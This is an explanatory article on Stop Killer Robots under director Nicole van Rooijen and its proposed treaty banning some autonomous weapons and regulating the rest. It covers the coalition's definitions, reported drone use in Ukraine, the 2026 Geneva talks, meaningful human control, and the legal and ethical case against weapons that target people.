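# Nicole van Rooijen's case for a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest

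## Nicole van Rooijen, her coalition and the weapons at issue

Nicole van Rooijen is the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants governments to agree a treaty banning two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulating the rest. Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human approval. Van Rooijen took the post in January 2025 and led the coalition through the UN talks in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules.

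She came to Stop Killer Robots from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions. In Stop Killer Robots' *Real Stories*, an interview on the coalition's website, she says she spent more than 15 years there, all of it on protecting civilians in armed conflict, partly in the field and partly in high-level negotiations. ICCR's *Nicole van Rooijen*, a speaker biography from a network of faith-based investors, lists postings in Côte d'Ivoire, Colombia, Zimbabwe, Afghanistan, Gaza and Jordan. Her last ICRC post before joining the coalition was Head of Protection for Asia Pacific, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Introducing our new Executive Director*.

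That background shows in how she argues. In the interview she assumes that wars will continue, and asks that those who fight them obey international law and use methods they can justify. She also says that letting machines make life-or-death decisions is "the end of our humanity", an objection that does not depend on the law.

The coalition started in 2012, long before van Rooijen's tenure, and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated it from then until March 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*. Wareham had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and the coalition still follows that tradition, which its members call humanitarian disarmament. They start from the suffering a weapon causes and bring in as many states and civil society groups as possible. By the end of 2025 the coalition had 301 member organisations in 76 countries, according to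 Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*. Nine of them, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, form a steering committee that sets its strategy. During 2025 the coalition also became an independent Swiss association based in Geneva. One member, Mines Action Canada, had handled its money and staff for several years before that.

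Van Rooijen announced in her message in the same annual report that the coalition now also works on AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems (software that advises commanders) and what she calls "the automation of harm by armed actors". She reasons that an autonomous weapon is only the last stage of a "pipeline of harm", which begins when someone collects personal data without consent and feeds it into algorithms that can eventually select people as targets. The coalition's main aim is still the treaty on autonomous weapons.

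The wider remit makes some of her statements harder to interpret. For instance, when she writes that a lack of oversight is already contributing to significant harm to civilians, she is referring to both autonomous weapons and military AI in general. Most of the harm reported so far involves military AI other than autonomous weapons, which the treaty would not cover.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

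The coalition's definition turns on how a weapon functions. It can be followed through a simple case, a drone that hunts air-defence radars:

1. Before the attack, designers or users choose a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that will trigger the weapon. Here it is the signal of a certain type of radar.
2. A person activates the drone and, as far as its design allows, sets where it may search and for how long.
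3. The drone's sensors collect data and its software compares them with the profile. Nobody approves anything during this period.
4. When the data match the profile, the drone attacks.

The person in this example has decided that something matching the profile will be attacked within some area and period, but not which object, or exactly when and where. Sensor processing determines those details. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a Stop Killer Robots policy brief, the coalition traces all its concerns to this gap between what the person decides and what the sensors determine. The drone will attack any object that produces the right signal, whether or not that object is a lawful target at that moment.

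A weapon can meet the definition without any AI, since a crude heat sensor wired to an explosive would do. The coalition applies the term to any system that meets the definition while in use, rather than to a class of hardware, as the term "landmine" does. The same drone could therefore be an autonomous weapon on one flight and an ordinary remotely piloted one on the next.

Several other technologies appear in the same news stories. The table sorts them by the coalition's test.

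| System | Who or what picks the specific target | What sets off the attack | Autonomous weapon? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remotely piloted drone | The operator | The operator's command | No |
| Fire-control system on a rifle | The operator; software then tracks the target | The operator's command | No |
| Weapon with automatic target recognition and human approval | Software proposes, the operator approves | The operator's approval | No |
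| Target-recommendation software | Software proposes, people decide | A separate decision to use a separate weapon | No; it is not a weapon |
| Radar-hunting drone as described above | Sensor processing | A match with the target profile | Yes |

Target-recommendation software causes the most confusion. Israel's Lavender and Habsora and the US Project Maven process large amounts of data and suggest targets. Stop Killer Robots places these systems outside the treaty in its *Frequently asked questions*, but warns that people may trust their recommendations too readily and approve them too fast. This limits what the treaty could do, because an army that bombed from a machine-made list, with an officer glancing at each name, would not be using an autonomous weapon.

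The coalition concedes that it is difficult to verify how much autonomy a system has and over which functions. A weapon that waits for an operator's approval may look identical from the outside to one that does not.

Stop Killer Robots, the coalition, reserves "killer robots" for the autonomous weapons it wants to ban, whereas journalists tend to use the phrase for all of them. It also wants to drop the word "lethal", which appears in the official title of the Geneva talks. Elizabeth Minor, its head of policy, told diplomats in September 2025 that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it (Stop Killer Robots, *Box I*, 2025). A weapon aimed at a vehicle or a fuel tank may kill everyone nearby, and a weapon aimed at people may only wound them. If a treaty covered only "lethal" systems, a state could argue that a weapon built to destroy equipment, or to injure, fell outside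 it. Minor welcomed a clarification in the draft under discussion in Geneva that the word does not narrow the scope, but she still wanted the word left out of any eventual treaty.

### What is known about their use in war

Until recently the coalition itself wrote that there were no verified reports of such weapons in use. By August 2026 it had changed its position. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing for governments, stated that armies were now deploying autonomous weapons and gave Ukraine as its example.

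The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its findings in detail. Operators had apparently programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software would choose the final target on its own. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone's developers had trained the system to recognise propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to steer around a building. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, called this the first documented instance of a Russian drone with an autonomous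 system killing civilians.

Some of the evidence is strong. The drone had no antenna for contact with an operator, and neither it nor the five or so drones flying with it transmitted any radio signal, so it is hard to see how a person could have approved the strike. That alone does not make it an autonomous weapon, because a missile that flies to fixed coordinates has no contact with an operator either, and the terrain images stored on the drone's small Nvidia computer could have been used only for navigation. The evidence for autonomous targeting is the code, which Ukrainian experts say listed the kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. Reporters photographed the same type of computer in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the account of what the software did comes from one side in the war.

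The case is probably what it appears to be, though narrower than the headlines suggest. People chose the petrol station, the software was meant to choose an object within it, and the deaths seem to have resulted from bad navigation rather than a mistaken choice of target.

Ukraine is moving in the same direction. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that its forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, with no reported deaths so far. Small Wars Journal (2026) relays a claim by a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, that drones had full authority to select and strike targets in an earlier test. Kyiv has not confirmed this claim, and its official policy prohibits using AI in the last stage of an attack. The tests Fedorov described are hard to reconcile with that policy.

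Others are more cautious than the coalition. *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (Keaten, 2026) reported that the UN and the ICRC had not confirmed any battlefield use when they renewed their joint appeal for new rules on 25 August 2026. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), published on the day the Geneva talks ended, still described humans as remotely in control for now. Much of the disagreement is probably about scale. Both armies widely use machine vision that locks on to a target after an operator has chosen it. This would most likely not count under the coalition's definition, because a person has picked the object. Weapons that pick their own targets appear to be in live trials.

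The coalition's August briefing mentions reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in US operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza, but it treats these separately from autonomous weapons. NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, but the figure does not show how many of those drones chose their own targets.

### The existing law and the Geneva forum

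Autonomous weapons do not operate in a legal vacuum. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon, and three of its rules come up constantly in this debate:

- Distinction: those who attack must tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former.
- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect from it would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
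- Precaution: they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes verifying targets, choosing the less harmful means where they can, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

All three rules place duties on people. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that the commander remains responsible for the lawful use of force: "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law." Much of the legal dispute is over whether a commander can still make the judgements these rules require when the processing of sensor data will later determine what is attacked, when and where. Van Rooijen's coalition thinks new rules are needed to guarantee that commanders can.

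States have mostly discussed such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to it on particular weapons, such as the one that bans lasers designed to blind, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the natural next addition. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can hold up the rest. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts drafted elements of a possible instrument, in successive versions known as the rolling text. The group's mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group finished on 5 September 2026 with a final report that Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes as "significantly watered down", though a record number of states by then supported negotiating binding rules.

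A treaty creates legal duties for the states that join it, and a state that breaks them has broken international law. A declaration creates no such duties, however many governments sign it. The United States launched one in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the coalition Stop Killer Robots dismisses as "feeble" in *The story so far*. Resolutions of the UN General Assembly do not bind states in this way either. The 164 countries that voted for one on autonomous weapons in December 2025 did not take on a legal duty to limit their weapons by doing so. But even a treaty does not bind states that stay out of it.

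### The proposal in outline

Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Retaining human control of weapons systems* (2018), a briefing for an earlier round of the Geneva talks, called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". The coalition now proposes a two-tier approach that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. It says this reaches further than a ban because it also sets rules for weapons that no ban would cover. It less often mentions the drawback, which is that the new approach accepts that some autonomous weapons will remain legal. The ICRC, van Rooijen's former employer, recommends much the same structure.

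On Stop Killer Robots' policy page, the treaty has these parts:

- A prohibition on autonomous weapons that do not allow for meaningful human control. The standard requires that users understand the weapon and its setting well enough to predict its effects, and that they can limit what it does.
- A prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, those whose target profile is meant to represent people. This one applies even where there is human control, because the coalition considers it dehumanising to reduce people to sensor data and attack them on that basis.
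- Positive obligations for all other autonomous weapons, which are duties on how states design, develop and use them, including limits on the area and duration of their use.

The Zaporizhzhia drone illustrates how these parts would apply to real weapons. Its reported target profile was a propane tank, so the ban on anti-personnel weapons would not have covered it, even though it killed three people. The treaty would either prohibit or regulate it, depending on how well its operators could predict and limit what it did.

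## Human control: the weapons it would rule out and the duties it would impose

The coalition's proposal uses meaningful human control to determine which weapons the first ban covers. For the remaining weapons, the positive obligations are meant to ensure that such control is maintained. An army that used a perfectly controllable weapon carelessly would therefore still break the treaty.

Stop Killer Robots gives two examples of weapons that fail the standard outright:

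- The user cannot limit where the weapon operates, or for how long.
- The weapon's mission parameters (the time and area of the operation, the type of target and so on) could change during the operation without a person's approval.

These are examples rather than a full definition, and the coalition thinks a weapon can also fail by being too complex. Lauren Barnard argued this for the coalition in Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the expert group in March. Barnard said that realistic simulations can indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, meaning those that always respond to the same input in the same way, but cannot reliably test more complex ones. The coalition believes that nobody could meaningfully control many of these complex weapons. Complexity may matter more than the two listed tests, because it bears on any weapon that recognises targets by machine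 learning, but it is the least developed part of the standard. A trained image recogniser with fixed settings is strictly deterministic, yet nobody can list in advance every scene that will trigger it. Barnard did not say whether such a system would be too complex.

For the weapons that remain, the main duty of users is to understand both the weapon and the setting in which they use it. A crew may know that its drone mistakes one tractor in fifty for a tank, but it cannot predict the outcome without some idea of how many tractors are in the fields that day.

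The Geneva drafts contain the more detailed limits. The expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed restrictions on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out autonomously. It also covered a responsible chain of command, testing, training, a way to deactivate the weapon in time or make it self-destruct, and steps against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), another March statement, the coalition urged states to keep all the draft's elements on meaningful human control and base binding rules on them.

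### A worked example

In this invented example, an army has a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Its target profile is the heat and outline of armoured vehicles. It carries a single warhead, and its crew has trained on it and knows its weaknesses. The table varies the search area, the flight time and whether the munition can revise its own target profile.

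| Version | Search area | Flight time | Target profile | Under the coalition's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 square kilometres of farmland, with no civilians in recent surveillance | 20 minutes | Fixed | Permitted, subject to the duties |
| B | 400 square kilometres, including two towns | 6 hours | Fixed | Permitted as a weapon, but this use probably breaches the duties |
| C | No boundary that the crew can set | Until it finds a target or runs out of fuel | Fixed | Prohibited |
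| D | As in A | As in A | Software can add new kinds of vehicle | Prohibited |
| E | As in A | As in A | Software proposes additions and the crew approves each one | Permitted, subject to the duties |

The crew of version A can judge the attack without knowing which vehicle the munition will hit, because it knows that anything armoured in those fields during the next 20 minutes is almost certainly military, that there will be at most one strike, and that civilians are unlikely to be nearby.

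Version B is the same munition with looser settings. Neither of the coalition's listed tests rules it out, because the crew could have chosen a smaller area and a shorter flight. But within six hours a tank may park beside a school, or an aid convoy may arrive in armoured cars, so the crew cannot predict the effects well enough. It would have to tighten the limits or not launch the munition. The standard does not specify where between 9 and 400 square kilometres control is lost.

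Version C raises the question of whether running out of fuel counts as a limit on duration. If it did, the coalition's test would rule out almost no flying weapons, because every drone runs out eventually. The sensible reading is that the user must be able to set the limit.

Version D is the most instructive, because its area and flight time are as tightly limited as version A's. Suppose it finds no tanks, and its software, having learned that lorries travel with tanks, adds lorries to the target profile. The crew made its legal judgement about armoured vehicles, not lorries. The coalition's wording would ban the munition because its parameters *could* change in this way, even if they never did. Version E keeps most of the same software but avoids the problem by waiting for approval.

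### The legal argument

International humanitarian law places its duties on people, as the December 2025 draft restated, so a person has to judge whether an attack is proportionate. To do that, they need a fair idea of what the weapon will hit and what will be nearby at the time. The crew of version A has this information, but the crew of version C does not, because its munition may strike anywhere within range, next to anything. The coalition concludes that a user in this position cannot make the judgement the law demands, however conscientious they are.

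The prediction need not be certain. An artillery crew knows roughly how widely its shells will scatter, but not exactly where each one will land. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the coalition, agreed in a 2025 statement to the expert group that absolute human control is not required. But it insisted that a person should exercise control at the time of the attack rather than long before, because the balance between civilian harm and military advantage can shift quickly. This constrains autonomous weapons, because the user's last decision always comes some time before the strike. A gap of twenty minutes is easier to defend than one of six hours, but Human Rights Watch did not propose a maximum.

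The argument about accountability builds on the one about prediction. Van Rooijen presented it to diplomats in May 2025, when she summarised 29 submissions that the UN Secretary-General had received from organisations, scientists and industry. According to her speech, Stop Killer Robots' *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG's report* (2025), civil society groups had argued that operators could not fully understand the likely effects of an unpredictable weapon, and so could neither prevent unlawful acts nor be held accountable for failing to prevent them. She also listed "Accountability cannot be automated" among the principles she found common to the submissions. In a March 2026 statement, the coalition made the same argument in its own name, saying that meaningful responsibility is possible only where there is meaningful human control.

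The standard reply is that autonomy does not remove responsibility. Under the December 2025 draft, states and individuals remain responsible "at all times" for their decisions about these weapons, and the coalition welcomed the draft's recognition that responsibility cannot pass to machines. How much of a responsibility gap remains depends on the case.

Suppose a commander launches version C, knowing that she cannot limit its effects, and it destroys a civilian bus. The ICRC regards the draft's ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as an expression of the existing legal rule against indiscriminate attacks. Her inability to predict the result is then central to the case against her, so it would be odd to treat it as her defence.

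Suppose a careful crew launches version A, and the munition mistakes a combine harvester for a tank and kills the farmer. Probably nobody has committed a war crime, because war crimes usually require intent or something close to it, although the state may still owe reparation. But the same would be true if a guided bomb went astray because a fin failed, and few people conclude that guided bombs create an accountability gap.

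The coalition's argument is strongest between these two cases, when the crew has relied on the manufacturer's assurances and thin testing. After a disaster, the crew might blame the software, the developers might blame the crew's settings, and a prosecutor might be unable to show that any one person knew enough to be guilty. The state would still be responsible, but perhaps nobody would answer for the deaths. Duties to test and understand the weapon would help because ignorance would itself become a breach. The accountability argument is therefore a good reason for the positive obligations, but it is probably too weak to justify the ban on its own. The argument about legal judgement supports the ban better.

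### The ICRC's parallel proposal

The ICRC arrives at its similar proposal by starting from predictability. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper from June 2026, has three parts:

- Ban unpredictable autonomous weapons.
- Ban autonomous weapons that target people directly.
- Restrict the rest, by type of target, geographical scope, duration, situation and scale of use.

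The coalition and the ICRC would probably classify most weapons the same way. They might differ on a version C whose software always does what its designers intended, which is to attack the first tank it finds, anywhere. The coalition's test bans this weapon because nobody can confine it. The ICRC's ban applies only if "unpredictable" covers where and when the weapon strikes as well as how its software behaves. The term most likely does, since the ICRC objects that users will often not know "who or what will be struck, or when and where".

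The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) is more specific about permitted targets. It recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can stop being so. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. A tank does not change status like this, so the user's judgement at launch is much more likely to still be correct when the munition dives. All the permitted versions in the table would meet this restriction unless someone added lorries or buses to the target profile. The coalition's treaty outline contains no equivalent rule and would be stronger with one.

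### What the Geneva text kept and lost

The expert group's draft of December 2025 used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of the coalition's phrase. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs Into Details* (2025) reported that states had argued over its meaning at their September 2025 session. The draft included much of what the coalition wants but differed in two important ways.

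The first difference is that the draft's ban concerned use. It prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law requires in the circumstances. An army could not normally fire version C under this rule, but the rule alone would not stop it from building and storing thousands of them. A separate paragraph dealt with manufacture and acquisition. The second difference is that the draft's language was weaker. States "should" ensure control through the listed measures, and the draft ruled out only *significant* changes to mission parameters without human intervention. If version D became a little less strict about what counts as a tank, the coalition's test would prohibit the change, but the draft's might not.

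The text the group adopted in September 2026 is weaker on several points. The table compares the two, drawing on accounts by Human Rights Watch and by the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text adopted in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law that control must serve | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |
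| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Design and development | Prohibitions and measures count here as well as in use | No reference |
| Manufacture, acquisition and transfer of weapons that cannot comply with the law | States "shall refrain", with an exception for training and countermeasures | No such paragraph |
| Understanding | States ensure that capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood" | Use and effects "can be understood" |

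On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty strongly recommended that the wording of the standard link "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The phrase delegates used at the end of the week links it only to "judgment".

In den Bosch explained some of the changes to delegates on 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Some states would not accept "shall" in the paragraph on manufacture because it sounded like a treaty, but replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He therefore removed the paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations, which Austria and Brazil regretted. He also changed the provision on understanding because he said understanding is difficult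 to ensure. This is probably the most damaging edit for the coalition, because its central duty is that users understand their weapon, and a crew may not understand a weapon even if it *can* be understood.

The December draft did not include predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability as requirements. The coalition asked for their return in March, and they were back by July. On 3 September Switzerland warned that any further deletion would endanger the whole package, but the final text omits all four. Human Rights Watch says that certain states, including Russia and the United States, weakened the text. The loss of traceability also weakens the reply that commanders stay responsible, because investigators need records to establish what a weapon did and what its users knew.

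A good deal survived. At a preparatory meeting the following week, In den Bosch told states that the text requires control and human judgment and specifies how people exercise them, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. But states agreed only on the words, not on their meaning. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on 4 September that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should decide the specific forms and methods of control for themselves.

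The text's scope is also narrower than the coalition's in one respect. In den Bosch recorded an understanding about weapons that users send against a "specific group of targets", such as a formation they have identified themselves. The text appears to exclude these weapons but still cover those that select freely within a class of targets. If the crew of version A launched at a tank column it had already spotted, the text's rules on control might not apply. They would apply under the coalition's definition, provided that the sensors determined which tank to hit and when.

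### Whether "meaningful" is too vague

The obvious objection to the standard is that "meaningful" has no threshold. Two armies could fly version B and disagree about whether their control was meaningful, and the word alone would not settle who was right. If each state also decides on its own forms of control, as Russia wants, the standard could end up permitting whatever an army already does.

The coalition and Human Rights Watch divide human control into parts that people can check. Stop Killer Robots calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component. In her September statement, Docherty highlighted four more from the draft: a responsible chain of command, operational limits, assurance that only a human can change the targets and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Human Rights Watch has also explained that a kill switch provides meaningful control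 only if the operator has time to use it. If a munition dives for eight seconds and the crew needs ten to notice a mistake and react, the switch cannot protect the people below.

This answers much of the objection. It gives clear results for versions A, C and D, and a military lawyer can use it to work out what to ask about version B, though not how much area or time is too much. Existing law has the same weakness, since proportionality depends on the word "excessive", which nobody has quantified. Armies still apply it, although they often disagree about the result. A treaty could reduce the uncertainty with firmer rules, such as the ICRC's limit to objects that are military by nature, which can be applied without deciding what counts as meaningful.

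"Context-appropriate" is no more precise, and Human Rights Watch thinks it invites abuse. Supporters of cluster munitions used to argue that armies could fire them safely at tanks in a desert, but states that owned them repeatedly fired them into cities and towns. Human Rights Watch concludes that the level of human control should determine which contexts are acceptable, not the other way round. The history is a fair warning about version A, because an army would still have it when the fighting moved from farmland into a town, but on its own it would also count against ordinary artillery.

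Networked weapons pose a harder problem for the standard. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Aurel Sari points out that the adopted text covers weapons and components merely "operating together". One sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may attack, with the roles changing as circumstances do. Sari notes that it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon. The crew of the loitering munition has only one drone to understand, but a commander who launches an attack through such a network may not know which machines will take part. The coalition's two listed tests concern the limits of the mission and do not directly address changes in the weapon itself.

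## The ban on autonomous weapons that target people

Stop Killer Robots would ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons even if their users understood them perfectly and confined them to one field for one hour. Unlike the coalition's other proposed ban, this one does not depend on meaningful human control. The *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) gives moral and legal reasons for it. The note predates van Rooijen's tenure, but the coalition still holds the same position in *Our policies*.

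### Where the line runs

The ban covers weapons whose target profiles "are intended to represent people", using proxies such as weight, heat shape, movement or specific biometrics. It does not cover weapons with target profiles for lorries, even if a lorry is carrying soldiers.

In an invented example, an army mounts a machine gun on a tower beside an ammunition depot to guard the perimeter. A thermal camera watches a fenced strip 200 metres deep. The target profile is a warm, upright, moving shape between 1.2 and 2.1 metres tall. Guards switch the gun on at 10 pm and off at 5 am. They have tested it in all weather and can stop it from a screen. Its software cannot change the strip, the hours or the target profile.

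The gun does well on the coalition's tests for human control because its guards can predict exactly what it will do, which is to shoot anyone who enters the strip. The coalition would still ban it. If the gun only raised an alarm, and a guard then looked at the picture and fired, it would not be an autonomous weapon. If the army replaced the human heat shape with a tank's, the gun would be a permitted autonomous weapon, subject to the positive obligations, even though a hit might kill the crew.

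The word "intended" could make the ban hard to apply. A manufacturer might describe a weapon's target profile as "any warm moving object over 40 kilograms" and claim that it is for vehicles. This would be a pretence if the weapon guarded a strip that only people ever cross, but its software might be identical to that of a gun guarding a road. The ICRC, which wants the same ban, words it to cover weapons "designed or used" to target humans directly, which would make the pretence easier to catch. A profile for rifles is even harder to classify, because a rifle is an object but in battle somebody is usually holding it.

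In 2021 the coalition argued that the ban would change little for most armies, because few of them used such weapons extensively. That still seems broadly right. In its March 2026 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the ICRC says armies typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Mines, which the ICRC counts as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, are an old exception.

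### The ethical argument

Van Rooijen's ethical case against these weapons has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine cannot recognise a person as a bearer of rights and dignity.
2. A weapon that kills people on the basis of sensor data reduces them to data.
3. Therefore, machines should not make life-and-death decisions.

Van Rooijen draws this conclusion herself and has put it more strongly, calling such decisions by machines the end of our humanity. The premises are easier to find in her coalition's statements. On 12 May 2025 Stop Killer Robots (2025) told a UN meeting in New York that an autonomous weapon does not see a human being but senses "a collection of data points". Van Rooijen summarised outside submissions the same day. In her summary, which the coalition published, civil society groups call the use of such weapons "fundamentally dehumanising" because the weapons cannot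 recognise the value of human life.

The coalition calls the second premise digital dehumanisation, which means reducing people to data and then using that data to make decisions that harm them. Software that turns down a loan application could also meet that definition, so the definition alone cannot explain why killing calls for a ban. The coalition describes targeting people as an extreme form of digital dehumanisation.

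The conclusion also doesn't follow without a further premise, that it is wrong to kill someone unless a person has considered whether to kill *them*. The guards at the depot know that anyone who enters the strip will probably die, and they have decided to accept that. In this sense people do make the life-and-death decision. But nobody decides whether to kill the particular man who climbs the fence to fetch his dog.

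Two of the argument's best-known defenders offer something close to this. Christof Heyns, the late UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in 2013 that a human being has to make the decision to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. He objected that machines would remove a moment of deliberation where one was possible. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School, argues that the law of war presupposes human agents because its rules need interpretation, and that taking a life requires informed, considered human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, draws on both. It argues that dignity depends on the process behind the use of force, so an autonomous weapon that never made a mistake would still violate it.

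Even when someone fits the description of a lawful target, those who decide on an attack can choose not to attack, as Maya Brehm points out in *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons. A guard with a rifle may let a frightened conscript run away. The perimeter gun's guards have given up that choice for the night, unless one of them is watching and stops the gun in time.

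### The legal arguments

In its advisory note, the coalition divides autonomous weapons that target people into those that select certain people and those that attack everyone in a place. It thinks both would raise legal problems.

A weapon that selects people must apply categories that depend on context. Soldiers are protected from attack once they clearly surrender, or when wounds leave them defenceless. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Brehm argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to classify someone as a target, even combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. One example from the literature is children whom an armed group has forced to carry rifles. The ICRC adds that users must judge every possible strike in advance, although a person's status can change quickly before the weapon fires.

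At the depot, an attacker who drops his weapon and raises his hands still has a human heat shape. Engineers could program the gun to spare anyone with raised arms, but a badly wounded man might be unable to raise his. They could add more exceptions, and better software would no doubt recognise more of them. Human Rights Watch considers it implausible that such systems could ever do everything the law requires, but a permanent ban should not depend on a forecast about technology.

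Selecting people as targets can also produce biased errors. Human Rights Watch cites a study of three commercial AI systems that classified people's gender from their faces. The error rate never exceeded 0.8% for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women it was above 20% in one system and above 34% in the other two. These figures show how unequal errors can be, but they do not measure how a weapon would perform, and a thermal camera does not rely on skin colour. Other risks are more specific to combat. Software trained on military records, in which most fighters are men, may treat male civilians as combatants, and a weapon may mistake a disabled person's assistive device for a threat.

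Stop Killer Robots told the Geneva expert group in March 2026 that developers can mitigate bias but cannot eliminate it, and called this a key reason for the ban. Soldiers' bias can also be reduced but not eliminated, so the argument needs a comparison of weapons with soldiers. Human Rights Watch makes one, arguing that people can learn to check their biases and can be held responsible for them. Another relevant difference is that a fault in a widely used target profile would recur in every weapon that used it.

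A weapon that attacks everyone in a place avoids the problem of selection, but it may be indiscriminate unless the army keeps civilians out. The coalition considers keeping them out unreliable in practice, and objects in principle because clearing an area shifts the burden of avoiding harm onto civilians. The law presumes that a person is protected if there is doubt about their status. The perimeter gun effectively reverses this presumption, because anyone inside the fence is a target and a shepherd who cannot read the signs has no way to show that he is harmless. Brehm acknowledges that the law already relies on fences and markings around minefields, but she worries that repeated use of such zones would weaken the protection of civilians generally.

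### Police and borders

Human rights law applies in peacetime as well as in war. It allows police to use force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, whereas an army may generally attack enemy soldiers simply because they are enemy soldiers.

If a government moved the perimeter gun to a border fence in peacetime, it would fire at migrants, smugglers and lost hikers, hardly any of whom would be threatening anyone's life. Adjusting the heat shape would not solve this, because a person's heat shape doesn't show whether they pose an imminent threat to life. Human Rights Watch adds that such a weapon could not calm someone down or negotiate, and that people might behave differently in front of a machine, which could classify their fear as aggression. At a demonstration, it would have to distinguish a protester who attacked someone from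 one who was defending herself. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee concluded that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly.

Amnesty International told the UN, and van Rooijen repeated in her May 2025 speech, that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would in effect keep autonomous weapons out of policing altogether. Police weapons, lethal or less lethal, are almost entirely for use on people, so the ban would cover a robot that fired rubber bullets as well as one that fired live rounds.

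This would work only if the treaty applied in peacetime, as Human Rights Watch wants. The Geneva talks have focused on armed conflict, and the expert group's final text refers only to humanitarian law, which does not govern ordinary policing. A protocol limited to war might not ban the border gun, though human rights law would still forbid most of what the gun did.

### A shell does not recognise dignity either

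Many philosophers doubt that the dignity argument applies specifically to autonomous weapons. Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales, writes in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) that there seems to be no convincing account of how these weapons violate dignity in a way that others do not. Lim similarly argues in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019) that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question.

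The simplest reply is that a person who can recognise other people decides to fire a shell. But an artillery crew can lawfully fire at coordinates ten kilometres away without seeing who is there. The crew does decide to hit a particular position now, whereas the guards at the depot decide at ten o'clock about anyone who turns up before five. This is a difference of degree, and limits on time and area can narrow it. It supports the coalition's rules on human control better than it supports a separate ban.

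No limit can remove the target profile. Someone has to write a description of a human being as a thing to shoot, and the gun then applies it to whoever comes along. Artillery uses no such profile. People will accept the ban if they see this as wrong in itself, but probably not if they see it as merely distasteful.

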